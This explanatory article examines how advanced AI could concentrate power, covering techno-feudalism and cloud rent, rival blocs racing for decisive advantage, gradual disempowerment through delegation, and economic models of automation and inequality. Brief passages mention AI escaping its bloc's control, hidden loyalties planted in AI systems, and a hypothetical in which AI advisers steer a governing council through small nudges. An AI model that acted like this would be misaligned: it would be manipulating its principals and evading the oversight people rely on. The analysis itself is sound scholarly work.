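# How advanced AI could concentrate power: techno-feudalism, rival blocs and the gradual loss of human decision-making

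## What concentrated power means and how the three routes differ

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take over much of the work that companies, governments and armies now employ people to do. Writers in economics, political theory and AI policy have asked whether it would also concentrate power, so that a small group, or the AI systems themselves, would make decisions that many people now share. They describe three main routes. In the first, known as techno-feudalism, a few companies could come to own what everyone else depends on. In the second, rival blocs of states and companies, each with its own AI, could compete until one of them dominates. In the third, usually called gradual disempowerment, people could hand decisions to AI systems step by step until they no longer control their own institutions.

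Power is already unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. The worry is that AI could concentrate power much further than this.

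### Power, authority and extreme concentration

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He considered this concept very broad and also defined a narrower one, authority, which exists only where people obey a command because it is a command. For example, a large bank has power over other banks if its market position lets it force them into a cartel. It has authority over them only if its managers can issue orders that the other banks will probably carry out whatever the orders contain. Weber added that power and authority shade into each other, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery. A company that sells indispensable AI services starts in the position of the bank, and much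 of the argument about AI companies concerns how far they could move from that kind of power towards authority.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), borrow from Weber and treat power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A scenario must meet three conditions to count as extreme concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower most people. The resulting order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

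Acquisition could happen in several ways. One laboratory or country might build up a lead over years, or gain one suddenly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability grows rapidly. Someone might also steal or commandeer the best systems, or plant hidden loyalties in them. Controlling compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on, could be another way. Stead and Hobbs also include the case of a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit, so wide access to AI doesn't prove that power stays spread out.

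Disempowerment is a separate condition because a group can hold power without using it against anybody. Disempowerment can be economic, military or political, and the political form includes mass surveillance and the capture of public bodies. It can also be epistemic, when somebody controls what other people can know and believe. Entrenchment corresponds to what many writers call lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to change. A head of state whose AI systems carry out orders directly no longer needs a coalition of generals and senior officials who might stage a coup. Values built into AI systems might persist after leaders die and societies change their minds. A society could also come to rely on AI so heavily that it has no alternative to return to.

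The test excludes many cases. A company that earns enormous profits for ten years and then loses them to a competitor may pass the first part, but it fails the last. A coup in one country, however brutal, would not qualify on its own, because Stead and Hobbs have global disempowerment in mind. The test has no threshold for "severely" and no method for establishing that a situation is irreversible, so two careful readers could classify the same case differently.

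### Four sources of power

Weber's definition covers power on any basis. To explain where power usually comes from, several writers on AI draw on the sociologist Michael Mann, whose history of power in human societies, *The Sources of Social Power*, distinguishes four sources. Ideological power comes from shared meaning, norms and ritual. Economic power comes from the production, distribution and consumption of goods. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is the regulation of a territory, which is the particular role of states.

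Each source of power can turn into another. Money buys political influence, and armies conquer states. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff compares power in this respect to energy in physics, which has no primary form. Military power is the contentious source. Schroeder notes in *The IEMP model and its critics* that most social theorists work with only the other three. Domhoff gives Mann's historical reasons for treating military power as a separate source. The earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory, and armies outside state control have made conquests of their own. Even a state's own army is usually a separate institution, which is why generals can overthrow governments.

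The separation is useful for analyzing AI. A company could hold vast economic power and command no soldiers, while a government commanded automated weapons that ran on the company's models. Anyone who predicts that the company will rule has to explain how it would turn its economic power into military power. Mann holds that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society.

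He also separates authoritative power, where someone commands and others knowingly obey, from diffused power, which constrains people without any command. Markets are an example of diffused power, and people usually experience their pressure as impersonal, even natural. The distinction matters for gradual disempowerment because there may be nobody giving orders.

### The premise behind all three routes

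Rulers and owners have needed other people's cooperation. Weber argued that anyone who wants to direct a large number of people normally needs a reliable staff. The staff may obey out of custom, affection, self-interest or conviction. Weber thought that self-interest alone makes for a relatively unstable arrangement, so every system of authority also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. Rulers and owners also depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and workers, who can strike. Taxpayers supply revenue, which gives even a selfish government a reason to keep them healthy and productive. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. The leader of an undertaking that large has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable.

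All three routes rest on the premise that AI could remove this need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator no longer depends on people to perform the key functions of the state if AI systems that follow the dictator's commands can perform them. 80,000 Hours argues that once machines do the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no comparable force, so strikes and uprisings no longer give them leverage.

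This premise holds only if AI systems are good enough to replace the people in question, institutions permit the replacement, and the systems obey. The last condition depends on alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its operators or users intend. Safety researchers generally consider alignment desirable, but a perfectly aligned workforce would also be more dependable than any staff a dictator has had. By contrast, 80,000 Hours points out that people who want to seize power may hesitate if they suspect that misaligned AI would turn on them.

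Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, doubted in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that existing institutions would adapt to AI in time. She said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and ability, and that it is not clear they will carry over to AI. Automation could also counter the concentration of power, because competition could put good models in everyone's hands and AI could make governments easier to scrutinise. AI could cause people to lose bargaining power, but how much they lose depends on law and markets as well as on the technology.

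### The routes compared

Techno-feudalism is the thesis that the owners of digital infrastructure (what the economist Yanis Varoufakis calls cloud capital) now live mainly on rent from the people and firms that depend on it. Rent here means income from controlling access to something scarce, rather than profit from producing and selling in competition. Applied to AI, the argument is that firms and governments build their work around a few companies' models and data centres until they can no longer do without them, which lets the owners dictate terms and resist regulation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends this to ordinary life, where taking part in society might come to require AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations. This could happen without anyone planning it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed discomfort at a concentration of power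 in the industry that came about by accident, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental…*.

In a race between rival blocs, groups of states and companies develop separate AI systems, and each group fears what the others would do with a lead. A lead large enough to let one bloc dominate all the others is called a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion could produce one, because a bloc that automates AI research early might improve its systems faster than the others can. It could then keep its rivals down by force or by less overt means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions filing patents on an unprecedented scale and using temporary influence to shape international regulation. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, the blocs that are behind catch up and the race may have no winner.

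Gradual disempowerment happens through delegation, without a race or a seizure of power. People let an AI system make a decision, or prepare it so fully that the human only confirms it. A bank might delegate its lending decisions, and a ministry its benefit claims, because the AI system does the job better or more cheaply. Together, such choices could lead people to lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents this as the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment, since people would keep voluntarily giving AI systems more power. Owners of capital might lose their influence too. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them with the landowning aristocracy, which held almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution but was later displaced. In an interview with Robert Wiblin,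 the computer scientist David Duvenaud drew the same lesson from kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. These analogies are good evidence that ownership and office can stop giving people power, but weaker evidence about AI, because the aristocrats and kings were displaced by other people.

| | Techno-feudalism | Rival blocs | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power at the end? | The owners of a few companies | One bloc and whoever controls it, or its AI if that escapes control | Possibly no human |
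| Does anyone intend it? | Not necessarily; firms pursue profit and market share | Each bloc intends to lead, though perhaps not to rule the world | No |
| Must AI be misaligned? | No | No | No |
| How fast does it happen? | Gradually, as dependence grows | Possibly very fast, after an intelligence explosion | Gradually, with no clear turning point |
| Which safeguard has to fail? | Competition, regulation and the ability to switch supplier | The balance between rivals, or an agreement among them | The practical ability to take decisions back |

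Better alignment would reduce the danger that AI seizes power for itself but leave all three routes open. The other safeguards can conflict. A government that merges its AI companies into one national project to win a race removes the competition that kept each of them in check. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to take over but easier for officials to do so.

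The three routes can also combine. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, places all US AI development under a single council. Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and another company draft most of the council's proposals, and the companies' executives get their way through thousands of small nudges. The executives could seize control outright but do not need to. In this scenario, the race with China leads to the council's creation, the council's dependence on Apex gives the company power over it, and delegation to AI systems completes the concentration of power.

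### Two difficulties with the names

The term "rival singletons", used in some accounts of the race, is a contradiction if taken literally. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Two such agencies could coexist only if they were too far apart to affect each other. On Earth, each would be a threat that the other had failed to prevent. The rivals are therefore would-be singletons, and if they settled into a lasting balance, there would be no singleton, even if a handful of people ruled each bloc.

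The term "singleton" is also neutral. For Bostrom, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be one. A singleton could grow out of broad support for solving problems that separate states cannot solve, such as arms races, without any bloc defeating the others. A badly governed state may lose out to competitors, lose people to emigration or learn from a better example abroad. The special danger of a singleton is that it has no neighbours, so none of these corrections would operate if it governed badly.

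Gradual disempowerment may not count as a concentration of power in the strict sense. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires a single actor or a small group that acquires power. If many AI systems run many institutions, and competition among those institutions drives the result, there may be no such actor. People would be constrained without anyone commanding them, which is closer to Mann's diffused power than to a dictatorship. Gradual disempowerment concentrates power only in the wider sense that humans as a whole lose it, whether or not anyone in particular gains it. In a milder version, most people lose influence while a few owners keep theirs, which could meet the stricter definition.

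### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. In their view, anyone who argues that concentration leads to catastrophe must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They add that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, because somebody still has to monitor and govern it.

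80,000 Hours considers the case that a world of concentrated power could go tolerably well, but does not find it very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that even people without a vote lived better than the richest do today. Rulers who could not lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents, and a single AI developer without competitors would be under less pressure to skimp on safety. But unchecked rulers have a record of atrocities, including the Khmer Rouge's murder of a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. Even a kind ruler whose position was secure would have no incentive to stay kind once other people's interests became inconvenient. A good outcome would depend on the character of whoever ended up in charge, and the people living under them would have no way to make them rule well.

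Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that standard. Humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, the objectives or the people in charge. A large market share, or a ministry that runs on AI, is therefore evidence about the early part of a route. Showing that the route ends in catastrophe also requires showing why courts, elections, competitors or a change of supplier could no longer reverse it.

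## Techno-feudalism: the argument about rent and dependence

A business that sells through Amazon, advertises on Google and keeps its records on Microsoft's servers is free to leave all three. According to the thesis of techno-feudalism, this freedom means less and less because most businesses can't afford to leave. The companies they depend on can then charge for access, much as a landlord charges for land. The economists Yanis Varoufakis and Cédric Durand developed the best-known versions of the thesis. Both draw on Marx, as do most of their critics, so much of the dispute is about whether "capitalism" is still the right word. For the concentration of power, the word matters less than how dependent businesses are and whether the owners of these companies could turn that dependence into control that nobody can undo.

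### Cloud capital and cloud rent

*The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (August 2026) restates the argument of Varoufakis's 2023 book, *Technofeudalism*. Varoufakis distinguishes ordinary capital, such as a tractor or an industrial robot, which makes things for sale, from cloud capital, which consists of networked machines that change people's behaviour. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa learns what its user likes and gains the user's trust by giving good advice. Then it recommends a product and offers to order it. Amazon had no part in making the product but keeps up to 40% of the price. Varoufakis calls this income cloud rent. He models it on what Ricardo and Marx called absolute rent, the payment a landowner receives merely for letting someone use the land.

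The same machine can earn both profit and cloud rent. Amazon earns a profit when it sells the use of its servers as a service, and cloud rent when those servers steer a shopper towards another company's cereal.

Varoufakis also denies that Amazon's website is a market. He compares it with Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry, which matched millions of buyers and sellers at prices directed from above. He argues that buyers in a market can deal with each other even when there is only one seller, whereas people on Amazon meet only if the algorithm matches them. The comparison works best where the platform also controls the price. He gives the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company whose software, he writes, sets prices based on each customer's past behaviour, so customers can no longer compare them. The comparison fits Amazon less well, because outside sellers there generally set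 their own prices and can also sell elsewhere.

Varoufakis compares platforms' fight for users to feudal lords poaching each other's peasants, rather than to market competition. He argues that Toyota beat General Motors with lower prices and higher quality, and that TikTok's success against Instagram was nothing like that. One could reply that people preferred TikTok's videos, which is a kind of quality. Once users have joined, every post, rating and purchase makes the platform more useful to them and harder to leave. Varoufakis therefore calls them cloud serfs, whose unpaid activity helps to trap them. The critic Henry Snow objects that users can leave platforms and do so all the time. Varoufakis answers that this freedom is only formal, like a worker's freedom to quit. His answer is more convincing for sellers than for shoppers, because a seller whose customers all come through an app may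 lose the business by leaving, while a shopper loses some convenience.

Varoufakis accepts that capitalism has always contained rent, from land, patents, monopolies and finance. He considers it new for a company to have power over other capitalists as well as over consumers. Google can push a business down its search results and charge it to climb back up, whereas an advertising agency worked for the manufacturer that hired it. People often attribute two claims to Varoufakis that he rejects. One is that the world is returning to the Middle Ages. He disagrees because companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft invest enormous sums in new machines and pursue growth as ruthlessly as Ford once did. The other is that data is the new land. If it were, a law giving people property rights over their data would be enough to end the system.

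Varoufakis argues that AI greatly strengthens cloud capital, which existed before it. Companies can sell AI by subscription, like an ordinary product, or use it to make their existing platforms better at steering people. He expects the second use to prevail. He argues that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that was no worse than ChatGPT, it showed that any start-up could wipe out the profits from subscriptions. An assistant that has stored years of its user's wishes and disappointments is much harder to undercut, and he compares switching to another one to a divorce.

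### A purchase for $100

Suppose an AI assistant recommends a $100 lamp, the user agrees to buy it, and the assistant's owner keeps $40, the highest share Varoufakis allows for. The other numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| | Sale through the assistant | Direct sale |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Commission | $40 | $0 |
| Cost of making the lamp | $45 | $45 |
| Seller's cost of advertising and taking payment | $0 | $25 |
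| Seller keeps | $15 | $30 |

Varoufakis counts the whole $40 commission as rent. Most economists use the word only for income above what it takes to keep a service going. If each sale costs the assistant's owner $15, including a normal return on investment, they would count $25 as rent.

The seller would earn $30 on a direct sale, twice the $15 it earns through the assistant, so it would break even by leaving if half its buyers followed. If only a fifth would follow, leaving would earn it just $6 for each sale it makes now. The assistant's owner could then raise its commission to almost $49 before the seller had a reason to leave. The fee therefore depends much more on how hard it is for the seller to leave than on what the service costs to provide.

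If a rival assistant charged $20, the seller would keep $35 per sale and would earn more by switching once about 43% of its customers switched too. The argument therefore depends on how attached buyers are to their assistants. Buyers are also dependent, since they see the lamp that the assistant chose and may never see the ones it passed over. The assistant's owner rarely depends on any particular seller, although it does need sellers as a group.

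Such a company becomes a gatekeeper when buyers and sellers can no longer easily reach each other without it. An AI agent could search, choose and pay on a user's behalf, replacing the search page, the shop and the checkout at once. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the first successful agents will, by default, belong to companies that run platforms or want to, and will act in those companies' interests. Users find it convenient to take an agent from a company they already know, and incumbents can buy or obstruct newcomers. A newcomer that succeeded anyway might only replace the existing gatekeeper.

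The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, published two reports on agents in 2026. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, published in June, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. With disclosure, the buyer of the lamp would learn about the $40, but the seller, who already knows about it, would gain little. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November, warns that agents could concentrate political as well as market power in a few companies. The political risk is plausible because people can ask the same agent which lamp to buy and what a proposed law would do.

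Companies that build applications on another company's AI model face a similar problem. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that model providers also compete with these customers, and can restrict how customers use a model or cut them off. It recommends neutrality rules for providers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans large platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

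### Durand's version: tolls and predation

Durand published his own book on techno-feudalism in French in 2020, and his version relies less on machines that modify desires. *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (Durand, 2022) borrows a definition from the historian Guy Bois, who described feudalism as small-scale individual production combined with a levy that lords collected by political force. Durand agrees that small-scale production has not returned, since people depend on each other's work more than ever, but he sees a resemblance in the levy. A few companies control the systems through which others coordinate their business, and what they charge is closer to a road toll than to a market price. For example, a supplier to Walmart enters its inventory in Walmart's information system, and the data there determines its orders.

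Durand calls the strategy behind this "predation". A predatory company invests to extend the area it controls, rather than to make more goods at lower cost as a productive company would. Feudal lords were both landlords and rulers, and he thinks technology companies are also beginning to blur the line between economic and political power. But he concedes that their position can be fragile. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook displaced it.

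Durand's main evidence is the weakness of the wider economy. *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025) reports that in the euro area, Britain and the United States, net private investment, which is investment minus the wear on existing assets, collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and had not recovered by 2024. Growth in output per hour worked has trended downwards since the mid-1990s. His 2022 essay also reports that between 1980 and 2020 the top 1% raised their share of income from 10.8% to 19.4% in North America and from 8.4% to 11.8% in Western Europe. He argues that digital tolls reduce the profits other industries can expect, so they invest less and productivity suffers.

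This explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because productivity growth began to slow before most of today's platforms existed, and the sharp fall in investment coincided with a banking crisis. Durand acknowledges that inequality, finance, trade and government policy also matter. His figures show that large technology companies grew without bringing a general boom, but they don't establish that the companies caused the stagnation. A better test would compare industries. If the explanation is right, those that pay platforms the most should have cut their investment the most.

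### Morozov's objection and Durand's reply

The writer Evgeny Morozov thinks both economists have mistaken ordinary capitalists for landlords. A landlord can live on rent without working. But *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) notes that Alphabet's spending on research and development rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and that Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov doubts that companies living on rent would spend and hire on this scale.

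He also explains Google's profits differently. In his view, Google makes a product, search results, from an input it gets almost free, and uses that product to sell advertising. Google pays most publishers nothing for the pages it indexes, whereas Spotify paid $10 billion for music licences between 2006 and 2018 and lost money throughout. Varoufakis replies that search results are not a commodity because nobody buys them. This disagreement is largely about definitions, since a seller that depends on Google for its customers is in the same position whichever of them is right.

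Morozov returned to the subject in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025. By then Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest $320 billion in AI infrastructure in a single year, and they were fighting price wars over AI services. He argued that other companies buy cloud computing to make their own products, just as they buy industrial equipment from Siemens, and that selling such production goods is not feudal.

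In his reply of December 2025, Durand accepted that the companies invest and compete, but wrote that feudal lords also tried to outdo each other, with expensive fortifications, military campaigns and lavish parties. He also faulted Morozov for overlooking that competition can end in monopoly. This answers the charge of idleness, but if techno-feudalism is compatible with heavy investment as well as light, the amount invested is not evidence for either side.

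Later figures on the AI boom are just as ambiguous. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* cites an estimate by S&P Global economists that data centres and related equipment accounted for 80% of the growth in US private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. Investment on that scale might end the slump that Durand describes. But the estimate also means the rest of the private economy contributed very little growth.

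Academic critics in 2026 mostly agreed with Morozov about the name, but described the companies as harshly as Durand does. Goodell Ugalde, in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, interprets AI investment as an outlet for capital that large companies cannot invest profitably elsewhere. If so, some of the money may buy neither better products nor more control. Jiang, in *Digital despotism or platform capitalism?* (2026), studies food delivery riders and finds an "algorithmic factory", an updated form of the discipline that factory owners imposed on workers. A review essay, *Living in techno/digital/neo-feudalist times* (2026), criticises two recent books for giving up the scientific value of the feudal comparison for the sake of political mobilisation. None of these criticisms implies that power is more widely spread than Varoufakis and Durand believe.

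### What happened in cloud computing

Cloud computing, in which companies rent servers over the internet, offers a partial test because it has already been through a price war. *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) describes how providers kept matching each other's price cuts between 2014 and 2016 and took heavy losses. AT&T and several smaller companies dropped out, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which had the most cash, pulled ahead and now dominate the market. Price competition then eased, and the three moved into more specialised services with better margins. Morozov is right that there was a price war, but it ended the way Durand describes.

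Many corporate customers, however, are less dependent on cloud companies than serfs were on their lords. Tan and Thelen cite a Gartner survey in which 81% of corporate customers used more than one cloud provider. Walmart rents Microsoft's cloud to compete with Amazon, and JPMorgan Chase uses cloud services to hold off financial start-ups. Some partners can bargain as equals. Microsoft arguably needs the chip designer Nvidia more than Nvidia needs Microsoft. But smaller firms, such as local banks, lack the staff to get the most out of these services, so they fall further behind.

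Even a customer with several suppliers can be vulnerable. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in December 2021, Delta, Southwest and Netflix had to stop services. Another failure in October 2025 disrupted Lloyds Bank, the British government's website and the messaging service Signal. Such failures show how many organisations depend on one company, but they are weaker evidence of its power, because Amazon could not deliberately cut off an airline without frightening other customers into leaving.

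### Observations that would separate the two sides

The two sides make different predictions about prices, exits and new competitors.

| Event | If techno-feudalism is right | If ordinary competition prevails |
|---|---|---|
| A platform's costs fall | Its fees stay level or rise | Its fees fall |
| A platform worsens its terms | Most sellers and users stay | Many leave |
| A newcomer offers something cheaper or better | It wins few customers, or an incumbent buys it | It takes business from incumbents |
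| AI companies need revenue | They turn from subscriptions to steering purchases | They can live on selling AI services |

The last row is the clearest test of Varoufakis's claims about AI, because he predicts that companies that keep selling AI as a product will switch to cloud rent or go out of business. He would be wrong if several of them earned good profits from subscriptions for many years. The results in the other rows could vary by service. An office might change its AI model in an afternoon, while a shop could take years to rebuild its customer base outside Amazon.

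The thesis is hard to test because profit is hard to separate from rent. Varoufakis admits that this has always been so, and that it is harder now that one machine can earn both. Snow points out that Alexa lost Amazon billions of dollars. Varoufakis calls this an accounting mirage, since the rents Alexa brings in appear elsewhere in Amazon's books. He may be right, but if losses aren't evidence against the thesis, profits are weak evidence for it. He considers the choice between "capitalism" and "technofeudalism" a matter of judgement in any case.

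### From collecting rent to ruling

A company that keeps $40 on every lamp cannot arrest anyone, levy taxes or ignore a court. In Weber's terms, it has power through its market position but no authority. For its owners to rule, governments would have to depend on the company as sellers do. A government would have to be unable to function without the company's systems, unable to replace them in time, and unable or unwilling to take them over by force.

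Varoufakis asserts that cloud capital is bringing industrial, financial and state power together in the hands of one class. Durand gives examples from the United States, including the growing number of government contracts for the data company Palantir and the executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who joined a military body without giving up their jobs. He worries most about money. The Trump administration has encouraged stablecoins, private digital tokens tied to an official currency, and Durand reports that Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X plan their own currencies. If people came to use these instead of official money, central banks could lose control of the financial system.

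These channels can also give governments influence over companies. A government can cancel a company's contract, for example. Tan and Thelen argue that data centres have made technology companies easier to pressure, because a company cannot move them abroad when it dislikes a law. They see this as one reason why technology executives have courted Donald Trump. Morozov adds that the American state did much to build Silicon Valley. Durand himself observes that in China the Communist Party has kept control of the industry, so dependence on digital technology does not determine who holds power.

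Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes two readings of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, where Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other technology billionaires stood near the president. Some observers saw the billionaires as new lords taking their place in government, and others saw them as subjects paying tribute. Conflicts between AI companies and governments are better evidence of which reading is correct than friendly occasions are, because in a conflict one side has to give way.

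The missing step is smaller for countries that rent their infrastructure from abroad. Tan and Thelen report that European policymakers fear a hostile American administration could cut off cloud services and shut down parts of their economies. But Washington would be giving the order and the companies would be carrying it out, so this is closer to domination by a rival bloc than to rule by the companies themselves.

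There is also the question of whether rule by the owners would last. The appendix to Varoufakis's essay contains a model of two rates of return, written here as π for the profit rate in ordinary production and ρ for cloud rents relative to what the platforms spend:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ\*)

dρ/dt = β(π\* − π)

The constants α and β are positive, and the starred values are thresholds. When cloud rents are high, owners convert productive capital into cloud capital, and the profit rate on the remaining productive capital rises. Once the profit rate passes its threshold, there is too much cloud capital for the economy to support, and the return on it falls. If the thresholds are fixed, the two rates rise and fall in cycles indefinitely, like predator and prey populations. Varoufakis then argues that both thresholds decline as platforms accumulate capital and need fewer paid workers, which pushes both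 rates towards zero. He does not estimate any of these quantities, and the collapse follows from the falling thresholds, not from the two equations.

If he is right, the owners of cloud capital are undermining their own position, and he expects increasingly severe crises. Extreme power concentration, by contrast, requires an entrenched order. Anyone who argues that techno-feudalism leads to it has to explain how the owners would keep their power after the rents disappeared.

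## Economic models of who gains when AI replaces labour

Most working-age people live mainly on wages, which employers pay because they can't produce much without workers. If AI systems and robots could do the same work, more of the income would go to whoever owned the machines. The owners could become extremely rich without collecting rent in Varoufakis's sense, because the ordinary return on productive equipment could be enough. How much workers would lose depends on how easily machines can replace them, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

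### Why a falling labour share is not a falling wage

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. To study it, economists often treat an economy's total output, Y, as the result of two inputs: labour, L, and capital, K, which includes machines, buildings and software.

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

The constant a sets the weight of capital, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures this. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 2% more capital per worker when the elasticity is 2, and about 0.5% more when it is 0.5.

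In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output. For labour that is (1 − a)L^(r−1)Y^(1−r), and for capital it is aK^(r−1)Y^(1−r). Multiplying each by the quantity in use gives the two total incomes, and their ratio is simple:

capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r

As machines accumulate, capital's share grows if r is positive (an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour above 1) and shrinks if r is negative, because extra machines are then worth little without people to run them.

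Suppose a is 0.5, there is one unit of labour, and capital grows from 1 unit to 100. At the start, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labour share is 50%, whatever the elasticity. The end depends on it very much. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula turns into Y = K^a × L^(1−a).)

| Elasticity | Output at K = 100 | Wage | Change in wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 3.9-fold rise | 99% |
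| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10-fold rise | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 5.5-fold rise | 9% |
| Infinite | 50.5 | 0.5 | None | 1% |

At an elasticity of 2, output grows so much that wages rise 5.5-fold. Capital income rises 55-fold, however, so the workers' share of output falls sharply. At an elasticity of 0.5, workers get almost all of the output, but their wages rise less because output only doubles. The labour share alone therefore can't show whether workers have become richer.

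It is a better guide to their bargaining power, which can fall sharply even as they become much richer. At an elasticity of 2, a strike by every worker would cut output by 75% at the start but by only 17% at the end. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would stop production completely at both points.

*Resolving the Automation Paradox* draws an optimistic conclusion from a related model. It proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that the actual share exceeds this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there.

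Wages could also fall. The economist Philip Trammell shows how in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025). Robots might become so numerous that land and other natural resources run short, leaving each worker less to work with. Or investors might stop buying tools for people and put their money into machines that work alone. Trammell concludes that theory alone doesn't determine whether wages would rise or fall, although in almost any model full automation makes labour's share of income much lower.

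### Trammell and Patel on inherited wealth

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then applied this reasoning to a claim the French economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

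In the past, extra capital was of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, so the accumulation corrected itself. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

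Full automation would end the correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute. Some people might still have jobs, even well-paid ones. But robots would remain useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

Ownership of capital is already concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers.

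If everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising instead, because some people save more and the rich have access to better investments. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. After a century, a fortune that grew at 12% a year would be six times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 10%.

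Poorer countries and people would also lose two ordinary ways of catching up. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for their underused workers, but this would not help once labour no longer limited production. New entrepreneurs have overtaken the established rich, but AI entrepreneurs would be property that owners could pass on to their children.

### The proposal for a global capital tax

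Trammell and Patel therefore think a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They think redistribution would be easier than today in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work.

The tax has to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. With returns of 5% a year, the lower-tax country has twice as much of this capital as the higher-tax one after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this takes one year. Today, other countries can punish a tax haven without much harm to themselves. But a haven full of robot factories might outgrow all of them and could then threaten any that tried to punish it. In that case, a race between rival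 blocs would obstruct the proposed tax.

Taxing land and other natural resources avoids this difficulty because nobody can move them abroad. But these resources account for only about 5% of world income, which limits how much the tax could raise. Trammell and Patel also suggest heavy taxes on large inheritances, rules that make it easier for companies to sell shares to the public, and a minimum rate at which the rich must spend.

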